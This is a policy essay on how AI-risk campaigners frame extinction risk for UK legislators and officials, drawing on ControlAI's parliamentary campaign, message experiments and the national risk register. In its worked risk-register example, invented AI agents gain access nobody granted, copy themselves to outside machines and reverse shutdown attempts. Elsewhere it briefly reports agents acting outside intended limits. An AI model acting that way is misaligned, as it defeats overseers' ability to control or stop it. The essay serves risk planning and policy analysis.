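*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives three psychological reasons why messages about extinction might fail. People defend themselves against reminders of death, often by dismissing the message. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems feels unrealistic. They also find it hard to engage with a danger they can't connect to their own lives. These ideas come from research on other subjects, including cancer care and advertising, and the paper applies them to the general public rather than to people who plan for disasters.

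### The reasons for saying "extinction"

The main argument for speaking plainly is that a softened message leaves out the reason to act. If a campaigner describes loss of control over AI as a tail risk, an official may reasonably treat it like other unlikely events and give it a page in a contingency plan. A campaigner who thinks extinction is a serious possibility within a decade probably wants limits on what companies can build, which no contingency plan provides.

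The language of national security has a similar problem, because a government that hears AI described as a powerful strategic technology may decide to build more of it. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads ControlAI's campaign there, told Ahmed (2026) in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that success would mean recognising superintelligent AI as a security threat and putting guardrails in place, but also "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities". These aims are compatible, but a minister could agree to the investment and ignore the rest. Hersey (2026) reports that in January 2026 Liz Lloyd, a junior technology minister, had already rejected a call for a moratorium on superintelligence, arguing that the UK could best protect itself by becoming a leader in developing and deploying AI.

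Candour may also earn trust. Leticia García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians, warns in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that people notice when a campaigner changes the message to please each party, and then stop trusting them. This should apply to officials too, since they can read a campaign's website before they meet its staff. But the warning is about contradictory messages, and campaigners can change their vocabulary without contradicting themselves. García Martínez also chooses explanations and examples to suit each listener.

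ControlAI has another reason for using the word "extinction", but it applies mainly to politicians. A politician who privately worries about extinction may keep quiet because everyone else does. Politicians who sign a statement that includes the word show each other that they share the worry, which they could not do by signing a statement about resilience. Civil servants can't publicly join them, so this is a weak reason for using the word with civil servants.

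### ControlAI's campaign in the UK Parliament

ControlAI's three-paragraph statement begins by reporting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of leading AI companies have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It then welcomes specialised AI, such as systems that advance medicine, but warns that "superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security". It ends by calling on the UK to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

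The statement is therefore partly a translation of extinction risk into terms the government already uses. It mentions extinction once, when reporting what experts have said. The campaign itself makes a claim about security and asks for something the government had already promised.

ControlAI showed the statement to a few MPs and staffers, who all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez sometimes believed them, but ControlAI kept the word because it considered the warning essential and had heard from only a few people.

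*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) advises against opening with "AI poses an extinction risk", because the politician will ask how, and a campaigner lacks the authority to make the case alone. García Martínez instead hands over the experts' 2023 warning about extinction, with its list of signatories, and explains who some of them are. One politician noticed Bill Gates's name on the list. García Martínez then explains how developers train AI systems, why they understand them so poorly, and how people might lose control of them.

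The published figures cover slightly different things:

| Date | Briefings | Support for the statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-May 2025 | More than 70 parliamentarians, plus eight meetings with staff only | 1 in 3 of the lawmakers met |
| February 2026 | 140 introductory briefings, 126 with parliamentarians and 14 with staff only | More than 100 parliamentarians |
| 5 May 2026 | More than 160 meetings | 125 parliamentarians; about 48.5% of those who were not already supporters when they were briefed |

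The first two rows describe García Martínez's own meetings, most of which a colleague also attended. Of the 140 introductory briefings, 42% were with MPs or their staff, 35% with members of the Lords and 22% with the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* gives a higher figure, over 200 parliamentarians briefed, probably because it includes other countries.

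The May 2026 figures come from an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in devolved legislatures. The 48.5% rate leaves out politicians who signed without a meeting or before their meeting started.

The rise from one in three to almost one in two is hard to interpret, and may owe more to momentum than to a better briefing. If the later rate covers all 160 or so meetings, about 78 signatures came from meetings, and nearly 50 people must have signed some other way. lgonza and the co-author attribute only five to ten signatures directly to emails from members of the public, so many of the rest may have followed a colleague's example. García Martínez reports that after the first 40 or 50 supporters, people began introducing the campaign to one another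 and signing became easier. Politicians briefed in early 2025 had also had another year to make up their minds.

The latest total for the statement is still "more than 125", which Ahmed reported at the end of July 2026.

### From signatures to a bill

Two debates in the House of Lords followed in January 2026. Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened the first by asking how the government would keep advanced AI safe and controllable, and quoted a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In the second, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI and thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The government was unconvinced; a few days earlier, it had said that people still disagreed about what superintelligence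 meant and whether anyone could achieve it (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

In March a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment to a government bill on cyber security and resilience. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted it with the organisation's help. The amendment would let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as a large-scale threat to critical infrastructure or a threat of severe harm to human life. It would also require the Secretary of State to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. The Commons had not yet considered the amendment in early May.

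Sobel introduced a separate bill on 8 September to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent AI. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI drafted it, that offenders could face large fines or imprisonment, and that the government would have a duty to seek a global ban. It is a private member's bill, which an individual MP introduces without government backing, and such bills very rarely become law.

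Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, was due on 13 November.

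Attention to the subject kept growing. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, describes plans to hold the debate in the Commons chamber on 19 November. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and that people must always keep control of it. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, reports that the Prime Minister will chair a new cabinet committee on AI and seek an international agreement when the UK leads the G20 next year. The agreement would cover human control, transparency, independent checks and misuse, but would not ban superintelligence.

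As the campaign moved towards legislation, the group behind it, known for its candour, changed its language without weakening what it was asking for. Sobel's bill would ban systems that could seriously damage UK security by displacing or getting around human authorities, a definition that is easier to write into law than "might cause extinction". In the Commons, Sobel spoke of sovereignty and of the need to "take back control".

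### What the record is evidence for

More than 125 elected members and peers signed a statement with "extinction" in its first sentence, after some MPs and staffers had said nobody would. This gives campaigners reason to be wary of confident predictions that politicians won't tolerate the word.

It is much harder to tell whether the word helped, because nobody offered a similar group of politicians the same statement without its first sentence. That version might have won fewer signatures because it seemed less important, or it might have won more. Some politicians may have signed mainly because they wanted the government to keep its promise on regulation. The first sentence is also true even if the experts are mistaken, so a cautious politician could sign without predicting anything.

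The success rate also covers only politicians who agreed to a meeting. It leaves out those who ignored the invitation, perhaps because AI extinction sounded absurd to them. This matters less to a campaign with hundreds of legislators to approach, but it is a serious problem for a campaigner who needs a reply from one particular official, such as the person responsible for the AI entry in a risk assessment.

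Public attention was rising throughout the campaign. García Martínez gives some of the credit to the spread of deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. In the summer of 2026, companies and the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, disclosed that AI agents had acted outside their intended limits. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament about these incidents on 7 September, the day before Sobel introduced the bill (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*). The letter and debates that followed therefore can't be attributed to ControlAI alone, let alone to the choice of one word.

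There is very little evidence about civil servants. ControlAI's plan includes informing them, but lgonza and the co-author assess only its work with parliamentarians. They also counted ministers' published meetings about AI from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and found at least 530 with the AI industry and its supporters but only about one with ControlAI. García Martínez has briefed the Prime Minister's office. Butler once ran the civil service, but signed the letter as a peer, free to take sides.

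### The comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author wanted to know whether 125 signatures in 16 months was impressive, so they compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns on subjects such as climate change, Europe and Palestine. They concluded that ControlAI was among the fastest and made unusually good use of its staff. It gained about 94 parliamentarians a year with roughly three people working on Parliament, or 31 for each of them. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, gained 87 MPs in about a year. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, gained about 45 parliamentarians a year.

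Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and has ControlAI staff among its founders and members. They also let ControlAI comment on a draft. They disclose all this and ask for criticism, but end by recommending more funding for ControlAI. They chose the comparison campaigns themselves.

Some of the figures are less favourable to ControlAI than they first appear. The People's Pledge total consists entirely of MPs, while ControlAI's includes peers and members of devolved legislatures. ControlAI had about 46 MPs after 16 months, or 35 a year, well under half the rate of the People's Pledge. The comparison also counts from December 2024, although García Martínez dates ControlAI's first briefings to September. Counting from September lowers its overall rate from 94 supporters a year to about 75. The writers estimate that Zero Hour had only one or two people working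 on Parliament, so it gained between 22 and 45 supporters per person. ControlAI's 31 is in the middle of that range.

ControlAI began without insiders, celebrities or an established organisation behind it, but it did have something most campaigns lack: a warning signed by Nobel laureates and the heads of the companies it wanted to regulate. Collecting signatures does not mean that policy will change. Friends of the Earth's climate campaign, The Big Ask, led to the Climate Change Act 2008, while ControlAI's campaign has not yet led to any law.

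Even on a generous reading, we can learn little about wording from comparing the eight campaigns. They differ in subject, decade, method and what they asked politicians to do, and none tried two descriptions of the same danger. The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that a small team can recruit legislators quickly by briefing them one at a time.

### Blank stares in Washington

The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress on AI safety, fared much worse. When its staff raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research, congressional staffers tended to respond with blank stares, and the meetings soon ended. The group saw no way to bring about a global moratorium.

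The group was reporting reactions to a request for a moratorium, so this is not clear evidence against candour. A congressional staffer could accept that superintelligence might cause extinction and still think that an American ban would only let China build it first. The group's representative named the fear of rivals pulling ahead as a major objection to a moratorium, and speculated that overcoming it might take protests as large as those against the Vietnam War, or very good evidence that the UK, the EU and China would join in. The group had not studied attitudes to a moratorium, but neither condition involves avoiding the word "extinction".

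ControlAI first made an easier request, asking for regulation that the British government had already promised. It also mostly briefed politicians, who could decide on the spot, while a staffer usually has to take a proposal to someone else. Lack of background knowledge could also explain some of the blank stares. García Martínez quotes a Washington advocate who met a congressional district office director in April 2025 and was asked for materials to help explain what a data centre is. Someone at that stage would probably struggle to respond to a proposed ban on superintelligence, however the advocate worded it.

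British events also suggest that the request matters more than the language. The government turned down a moratorium in January and a ban in September, but by the end of November Prime Minister Burnham was describing loss of control in alarming terms and asking for international safeguards. He had accepted much of the warning but not the ban. Legislators can now talk openly about a ban, since more than 70 of them signed September's letter. Pinsent Masons reported in September that Senator Bernie Sanders was expected to introduce a similar bill in the United States, though it seemed unlikely to get far. ControlAI has nonetheless briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices.

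Nobody has properly separated the effect of the word "extinction" from the effect of asking for a ban. A campaign could test them separately with four versions of a briefing, with or without the word and ending in a request for either a ban or a safety review. Until someone tries this, the American experience is a good reason to be careful about opening with a ban, but not to hide what the ban is meant to prevent.

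### What experiments on the public add

Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three each about jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

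Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. The abstract describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages against each other. It can't show that hearing about extinction puts people off or leads them to do nothing, and the researchers did not count actual petitions or letters. With only three messages on each theme, one badly written line can lower a theme's average, as the researchers found with mental health. Several of the researchers work for organisations that try to involve the public in AI policy, and they argue for using everyday harms to create demand for regulation. Their results are useful to someone planning that kind of campaign.

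They are much less useful to someone preparing to meet an official. A member of the public who cares about jobs can sign a petition for AI regulation in general. An official who becomes concerned about jobs will more likely pass the matter to the people who handle employment, who will work on retraining. A campaigner who wants action on loss of control has to talk about it at some point.

In three survey experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. The 10,800 participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Overall, people worried more about immediate harms. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present problems such as bias and misinformation.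 This suggests that campaigners can mention extinction without making listeners care less about those problems. However, the experiments did not test budgets, and it is harder for a department to fund work on both than for a person to worry about both.

### How to choose

British ministers and officials already describe the danger in terms that fall between "resilience" and "extinction". Narayan's statement in September warned of "a significant risk to public safety and national security" if AI advanced faster than the means of controlling it, and did not mention extinction. The AI Security Institute's director and its director of research wrote to the Prime Minister in similar language, which is about the closest public evidence of how officials themselves discuss the subject. Self quotes their belief, which they hold with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability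 to "oversee and control them". A campaigner who speaks of losing control over AI is now using the government's own terms, which describe the danger far better than "resilience" does.

A sensible rule is to use the listener's terms for the hazard and the action, and to use the word "extinction" wherever the request makes no sense without it. In practice this might mean:

| Audience and purpose | What to lead with | When to mention extinction |
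| --- | --- | --- |
| A legislator who might take a public position | The experts' warning and the names behind it | At the start |
| An official you are meeting to learn about their work | The risks they already manage | When they ask what brought you there, or when you describe your own work |
| An official who might assess or plan for an AI risk | Loss of control, and a specific event it could cause | In a sentence explaining why the worst outcome goes beyond that event |
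| An official who works on pandemics, food or power cuts | The number of people affected and for how long | Only if you think this hazard could really cause it |
| A minister who might restrict AI development | Human control and national security | When explaining why preparing to respond would not be enough |

With the second and third audiences, a campaigner needs only a sentence or two, such as: "Many AI scientists think this could end in human extinction, and so do I. Today I'd like to ask about something smaller that your team could look at." The official then knows why the campaigner cares and can still discuss the smaller proposal on its merits. A campaigner can also use both vocabularies in one sentence, as the former defence secretary Des Browne does. Writing for the security think tank RUSI, Browne (2026) argues that no state has an interest in a technology that would take away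 every state's sovereignty and "could extinguish humanity".

A campaigner can honestly use milder terms only if they fit what the campaigner believes about the risk. "Tail risk" means a very unlikely one, so it is the wrong term for someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in five. "Resilience" suggests that a country could recover, which is impossible after extinction. Campaigners can talk mainly about power cuts if better preparation for them would help, but they can't pretend that a power cut is the worst outcome they fear, or that backup generators would deal with that outcome. Nor can they tell a legislator that extinction is likely this decade and then assure an official that they are only interested in contingency planning.

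Plain talk of extinction can mislead too. The experts who signed the 2023 warning called extinction from AI a risk that deserves priority, but did not say how likely it was. If a politician concludes from the list of famous names that all of them expect AI to kill everyone, the campaigner has to correct the mistake, even though it helps the campaign.

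## Fitting an existential risk into a government risk assessment

An official who agrees that loss of control over AI deserves attention will need to describe it in the same format as floods and power cuts. The example below uses the British format. Its scenario is invented, a real assessor would have to defend its scores, and no department has endorsed any of it.

### A worked example

| Part of the entry | Illustrative content |
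| --- | --- |
| Scenario | A software supplier uses AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) to maintain computers at several banks and electricity companies. During one task the agents acquire access that nobody granted them, copy themselves to outside computers and reverse attempts to shut them down. Card payments and bank transfers fail across the UK for ten days and work unreliably for three more weeks. Several regions have rolling power cuts for two weeks. Engineers regain control by disconnecting and rebuilding the affected systems. |
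| Time window | Five years, as for accidents |
| Likelihood | 2 (0.2–1%), with low confidence and a plausible range from 1 to 3 |
| Impact | 5 (catastrophic) |
| Risk owner | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), supported by the Treasury on payments and the energy department on electricity |
| Existing safeguards | The AI Security Institute's tests and research; continuity plans at banks and electricity companies; backup generators at critical sites |
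| Warning signs | Agents that gain forbidden access or resist shutdown in tests; near misses in which staff struggle to revoke an agent's access; one supplier's agents holding administrator rights at many essential companies |
| Gap to close | There is no published procedure for ordering an AI company to suspend its agents in an emergency. The three departments and an AI company could work through one in a day's exercise. |

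The scenario stops well short of extinction, because British assessors leave out highly unlikely extremes and emergency planners need a situation where they can still act. The agents in it could cause a blackout without aiming to, while keeping engineers out of machines that the agents are using for another task.

The scenario combines a payments failure with a power cut because the 2026 register already has entries for digital failures and for power cuts, so officials could reject either one alone as a duplicate. The combination is harder to dismiss because shops can usually take cash when card payments fail, but cash machines need electricity.

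Choosing the time window is awkward. This scenario counts as an accident because nobody in it intends harm, so it is assessed over five years. But attacks are assessed over only two years because those threats change faster, and AI changes at least as quickly. An assessor could use the five-year window and still borrow two questions that analysts ask about attackers: how capable they are, and how vulnerable the target is.

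There are no past events of this kind to calculate a frequency from, so a sensible start is to look at neighbouring entries. The matrix in the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives a regional failure of the electricity network a 1–5% chance, and a technological failure at critical financial market infrastructure, such as the systems banks use to settle payments, a chance of more than 25%. According to The Record, an earlier edition put a nationwide grid failure at 1–5%. A failure of both payments and regional power from one particular cause should be less likely than a regional power failure from any accidental cause, which suggests a score of 2, or 3 at most.

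The incidents in the summer of 2026, in which AI agents acted outside their intended limits, are a reason to choose a higher score within that range. Uncertainty about the whole subject is a reason to state low confidence in the score. The House of Lords Library says that the routes to loss of control identified by experts are theoretical, and that their likelihood and impact are uncertain. A campaigner who thinks the right score is 4 can say so, but would also have to argue that the official figure for regional power failures is too low, because a failure caused by AI agents would count towards that figure.

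The impact score combines seven judgements:

| Dimension | Score (0–5) | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human welfare | 4 | Several hundred deaths, mainly among people who depend on powered medical equipment or wait too long for an ambulance |
| Essential services | 5 | Payments, power, fuel and food deliveries fail at the same time |
| Economy | 5 | Tens of billions of pounds |
| Public behaviour | 4 | Panic buying and queues for cash |
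| Security | 3 | Police systems work only some of the time |
| International order | 2 | Foreign banks and trading partners lose money |
| Environment | 1 | Sewage spills where pumps lose power |

The economic score comes from simple arithmetic. The UK produces a little over £8 billion of goods and services a day, so losing a tenth of that for three weeks would cost about £17 billion. Other scores, such as the one for security, depend much more on judgement. The seven scores average 3.4, but the overall score is 5 because, according to the 2026 guide, the most severe consequences drive the result. Officials should be able to see the separate scores, so that a disagreement about sewage doesn't put the whole entry in dispute.

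DSIT is the natural owner of this risk because it already works on loss of control. In February 2026, an MP asked in a written question how the government coordinates preparedness for loss-of-control scenarios across departments. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied in March that the AI Security Institute was researching whether AI systems could evade control, and that its Alignment Project was distributing up to £27 million for research on making AI systems behave as intended. He named no emergency plan or coordinating body. A classified plan may exist, but a campaigner has good reason to ask about both.

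*Preparing for AI emergencies*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, describes a more ambitious proposal from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The think tank wants the government to have emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models. It also wants regular tests of readiness that include the leading companies. A civil servant can't create legal powers but can organise an exercise, which might show whether the existing powers are enough.

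### What the scores leave out

Because the top impact band has no upper limit, a disaster that kills 1,001 people gets the same score for deaths as human extinction. The upper limit of each lower band is about five times that of the band before. If the scale continued at that rate, Covid-19 would score 8, since more than 230,000 people in the UK died with the disease. The death of everyone in the UK would score 11, and the death of everyone on Earth 14.

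Assessors do consider how long harm lasts, but permanent harm can't score above 5 either. Westminster Brief records a member of the House of Lords quoting the AI Security Institute's warning of a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" in a worst-case scenario. The worked example, in which power returns within weeks, already scores 5 for impact, so an entry for an irreversible loss of control could not score higher.

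This limit makes some sense for planning a response, because once every ambulance and hospital bed is in use, a higher score would not change what anyone does. The limit is much harder to defend when officials use the matrix to decide what to prevent. In 2026 a pandemic and a failure of the water supply are in the same square, although a bad pandemic could kill far more people. Officials have to read both entries to find this difference, so a minister who sees only the chart will miss it.

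A five-year window causes a different problem. Suppose experts thought that irreversible loss of control was almost impossible for the next five years and had a 10% chance of happening in the five years after that. The correct likelihood score today would be 1. But if the safeguards took six years to build, officials would need to start now, even though the low score would make almost everything else look more urgent.

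Writing a single scenario can also lead planners to prepare for that scenario alone. The AI example would encourage them to store cash and test generators. Neither would help if the agents stayed hidden for months and disrupted nothing until people could no longer stop them, or if companies and ministries gradually handed over so many decisions that nobody could take them back. A gradual handover has no clear first day, so an emergency planner would have trouble knowing when to start.

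The UK made this mistake with pandemics. *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach to UK Risk*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2021), includes an analysis by Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon, research affiliates at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They noticed that in the last public register before Covid-19, the government said emerging infectious diseases could cause "up to 100 fatalities". In its pandemic strategy, the government assumed the disease would be influenza and included no plan for a lockdown. Countries that had dealt with SARS, another coronavirus, in the early 2000s had better plans for Covid-19.

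Hilton and Baylon also thought that the British assessment excluded too many risks whose likelihood was hard to estimate and concentrated too much on recent events. Ord gives the example of volcanic ash, which the government added to its assessment only in 2012, after eruptions in 2010 and 2011. There was already good evidence from the 1700s that an Icelandic eruption could affect the UK, so a lack of data was not the only obstacle.

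A risk without precedent may also lack an owner. If AI agents disrupted banks and power stations, three departments could each regard the other two as responsible. Officials can manage their own risks properly while nobody is responsible for how those risks connect. *When digital systems fail*, from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, describes an escalating collapse of digital systems as a plausible scenario that current risk management arrangements were not designed to address.

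### The repairs that people have proposed

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, on resilience and preparedness, found in July 2024 that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The inquiry recommended that the government assess a wider range of scenarios for each risk instead of relying on a single reasonable worst case. It also recommended considering longer-term risks, how emergencies combine, and prevention as well as response. All of these changes would help the government assess risks from AI. One scenario could cover a short outage, another a hidden AI system that people can still stop, and a third a system that nobody can stop, for which the only useful plans are preventive.

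The government had already moved a little in this direction in 2023, when the Cabinet Office broadened its pandemic scenario. Some risks also have several scenarios. Flooding, for example, has coastal, river and surface water scenarios, because the government adds a scenario when it would have substantially different effects or need a different plan. In June 2025 the UK government replied to the inquiry that it had made extensive reforms but "must go further". In July 2026 the Cabinet Office reported that it was reviewing the method to consider multiple scenarios for each risk, with changes from 2027. Now is therefore a good time for campaigners to offer their views on how to assess loss of control.

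Several scenarios also take several times the work, and an overstretched department could write five thin ones without planning properly for any of them. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which draws on the academy's review of the British method, recommends using scenarios to explore uncertainty. By that standard, a new scenario is worth the effort if it would change what planners do, even if it is about as likely as the existing one.

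The UK government has gone further in treating chronic risks separately. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 of them without putting them on a matrix, because officials found that estimates of likelihood and impact worked poorly for long-running problems. Instead, they collected evidence, held workshops about possible futures, and mapped how the risks might affect each other and cause emergencies. The document also includes an exercise that organisations can run themselves. A group picks several chronic risks, perhaps at random, writes a short story about how they combine, and follows the consequences from one year to more than twenty years ahead. One sample story combines AI-designed ransomware with a shortage of cyber security staff.

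This approach suits a gradual transfer of decisions to AI systems much better than a five-year score does. It works less well for the example with the payments and power cuts, which would need an emergency response within hours. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, but loss of control could be chronic, acute, or one followed by the other.

In December 2021 a House of Lords committee on risk assessment and risk planning published *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. The committee criticised the government for looking only two years ahead in its risk assessment and for being too secretive. It argued that officials paid too little attention to unlikely but very severe disasters, and called for an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a Government Chief Risk Officer.

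Ord had proposed something similar, borrowing a model from finance called the three lines of defence. In this model, one group owns a risk, a second oversees how the first handles it, and a third audits both. In his proposal, the first line would be eight new units within departments, each with two to six civil servants, covering subjects such as AI, biological security and the electricity grid. A chief risk officer with a central office would form the second line, assigning risks to ministers and holding them to account. The third would be an independent National Extreme Risks Institute with 13 staff and the right to raise its own money.

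The three lines would cost £4.12 million a year, and Ord wanted another £4.14 million for the first improvements. In *Three lines of defence*, his evidence to the Lords committee, he proposed giving the chief risk officer's job to a new deputy national security adviser instead. He cared less about the title than about the seniority. Whoever held the post would need strong support from the head of the civil service and enough independence to challenge departments.

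| Proposal | Position in the UK by late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Several scenarios for each risk | Partly adopted; the government is reviewing its method, with changes due from 2027 |
| Separate treatment of chronic risks | Adopted, with a public analysis since 2025 |
| A window longer than two years | Adopted for accidents and natural hazards, which now have five years; attacks still have two |
| Risk units in departments | DSIT has its own AI risk register and the AI Security Institute, but the government has not created Ord's set of eight units |
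| A chief risk officer | Not adopted; another Lords committee asked for a Chief Resilience Officer in November 2026 |
| An independent institute | Not adopted; the Cabinet Office piloted panels of outside experts in December 2025 |

The government has spent far more on AI than Ord asked for. His AI unit would have had three officials and cost about £260,000 a year, while the Alignment Project alone has up to £27 million. But the government did not create the posts with authority over departments. There are now five Chief Resilience Officers, but they work with local resilience forums and have no power over Whitehall. The expert panels are probably the closest thing to Ord's third line, since they will examine whether the government is ready for the most severe emergencies. However, the Cabinet Office organises them, so they lack the independence Ord wanted for his institute.

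None of this shows that Ord or the Lords committee caused the changes. Covid-19 had given the government strong reasons to make them, and many other people were recommending similar things.

### Where AI appears in registers now

The contents of the 2025 British register list no risk specifically about AI, and none of the new entries the government announced for 2026 is about loss of control. The government does monitor how AI affects existing risks, and the 2026 guide mentions that AI can make cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. The Cabinet Office's July report mentions risks from AI to jobs, the economy and social trust, with deepfakes as an example.

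In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss of control of AI. Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis answered in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the government treats AI as a chronic risk and that DSIT has a separate AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios. A campaigner would therefore be wrong to tell a British official that the government has never considered loss of control, and would do better to ask how severe DSIT's scenarios are, who owns them, and whether the departments responsible for electricity and payments have seen them.

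Risk owners must show how chronic risks feed into acute ones, so a campaigner can also get a chronic risk considered in the main assessment without a new entry. The owner of the electricity risk could add AI agents as a possible cause of a power failure, then check whether the usual recovery plan would still work if the failure also involved the computers that engineers rely on.

The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) is a useful precedent for publishing a specialist register. It describes significant health risks over the next five years in more detail than the national register does. A public version of DSIT's list would let outside researchers point out missing scenarios, although the department would have good reasons to leave out details that could help an attacker.

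In the United States, federal law defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" (govinfo), and defines global catastrophic risk separately. Its examples include accidental threats from emerging technologies, which is broad enough to cover loss of control of AI without mentioning it. American campaigners can use the word "existential" with an official and point to the statute. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) examines AI alongside pandemics, nuclear war, severe climate change, supervolcanoes and asteroid impacts, but it is a research assessment, not a register with an owner for each risk. FEMA's index covers only natural hazards.

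Ireland's strategic assessment has an AI entry, but the entry's title does not mention loss of control, and AI is not among the top four risks in the country's emergency assessment. All three governments recognise AI as a source of risk, but none names loss of control as an emergency in its main public register.

### How space weather got onto the British register

Severe space weather is a useful comparison because it was once a concern mainly for physicists and engineers. Eruptions on the Sun can disturb the Earth's magnetic field, damage satellites and send currents through power lines. The largest storm on record was in 1859, when the most vulnerable technology was the telegraph. In March 1989 a much smaller storm cut off power to about six million people in Quebec for nine hours. The UK had never suffered a comparable blackout.

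Volcanic ash closed much of Europe's airspace in 2010, which led British officials and politicians to ask what other rare natural hazards they had missed. Space scientists could already name one, solar storms. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee used solar storms as one of four case studies in its 2011 inquiry into scientific advice in emergencies, along with swine flu, volcanic ash and cyber attacks. The government included severe space weather in its public risk register in 2012.

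Experts then made the risk more concrete. In 2013 the Royal Academy of Engineering estimated that an extreme storm could damage about 13 large transformers in Great Britain, and looked separately at effects on satellites, aircraft and navigation. The Met Office opened a centre for forecasting space weather in 2014. By 2025 the risk had an impact score of 4 and a 5–25% chance of occurring within five years, and both ratings are the same in 2026.

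This suggests that a specialist risk can enter a register without a disaster at home, particularly if experts have a scenario ready when another event makes officials look for one. It also helps to describe the damage in units an official can plan around, because a department can order spare transformers but can do little with a general warning about the Sun. For AI, the equivalent might be the number of payment systems that depend on one supplier's agents, and how long each could operate without them.

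The comparison with space weather is less encouraging in other ways. Space scientists had measurements, a physical theory and the Quebec blackout, whereas campaigners on loss of control have test results and some real incidents but no past catastrophe. Forecasting solar storms and protecting the grid threatens no industry, but an effective response to loss of control might restrict some of the most valuable companies in the world. Space weather is also easy to find as an example because it reached the register, and nobody has counted the specialist worries that had good evidence but never did.

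### Can a place on the register make a risk look too safe?

Some campaigners will object that turning an existential risk into a register entry makes it seem more manageable than it is. The worked example reduces a danger that could end human history to a few weeks of rolling power cuts. Departments may then prepare for the power cuts and think they have dealt with the risk. A minister can also reassure Parliament that the risk is on the register, even if nobody has a plan for it.

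Pandemic influenza shows that a government can recognise a risk and still leave gaps in its preparations. It had topped the UK's list of concerns since the swine flu pandemic of 2009. The risk had a high score and an owner, and the government had written a strategy, stockpiled medicines and protective equipment, and held a large exercise in 2016. Even so, the country entered 2020 without a plan for a lockdown. Loss of control has had much less attention, and a minister has already answered a question about preparedness by listing research projects.

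The best reply is that leaving a risk off the register does not produce better preparation. Without an entry, no department has to run an exercise or explain why it lacks a plan, and auditors have nothing to compare departments' work with. The influenza plans also failed partly because they covered too narrow a scenario, which officials can correct. Countries that had experienced SARS had better plans, which suggests that preparation helps when it fits the danger. But their officials and citizens also remembered an outbreak, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the plans.

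The objection is stronger for extinction than for pandemics, because no response plan helps after everyone has died. An entry that leads only to response plans therefore does not reduce the existential part of the risk. If a department offers an entry with no preventive work, a campaigner should accept it for its value in smaller emergencies and keep asking ministers and legislators for prevention.

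A note below the scores in the worked example could make this clear: "This scenario assumes that people regain control. If they could not, the response measures in this entry would not work. The risk owner should report separately on how the government is preventing that outcome."

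## Stating probabilities and admitting uncertainty

In the worked example, comparable entries on the register helped to set the likelihood score. The register has no comparable entries for human extinction or permanent loss of control, so a campaigner needs a number from elsewhere, and an official will want to know how it was estimated.

### Where the estimates come from

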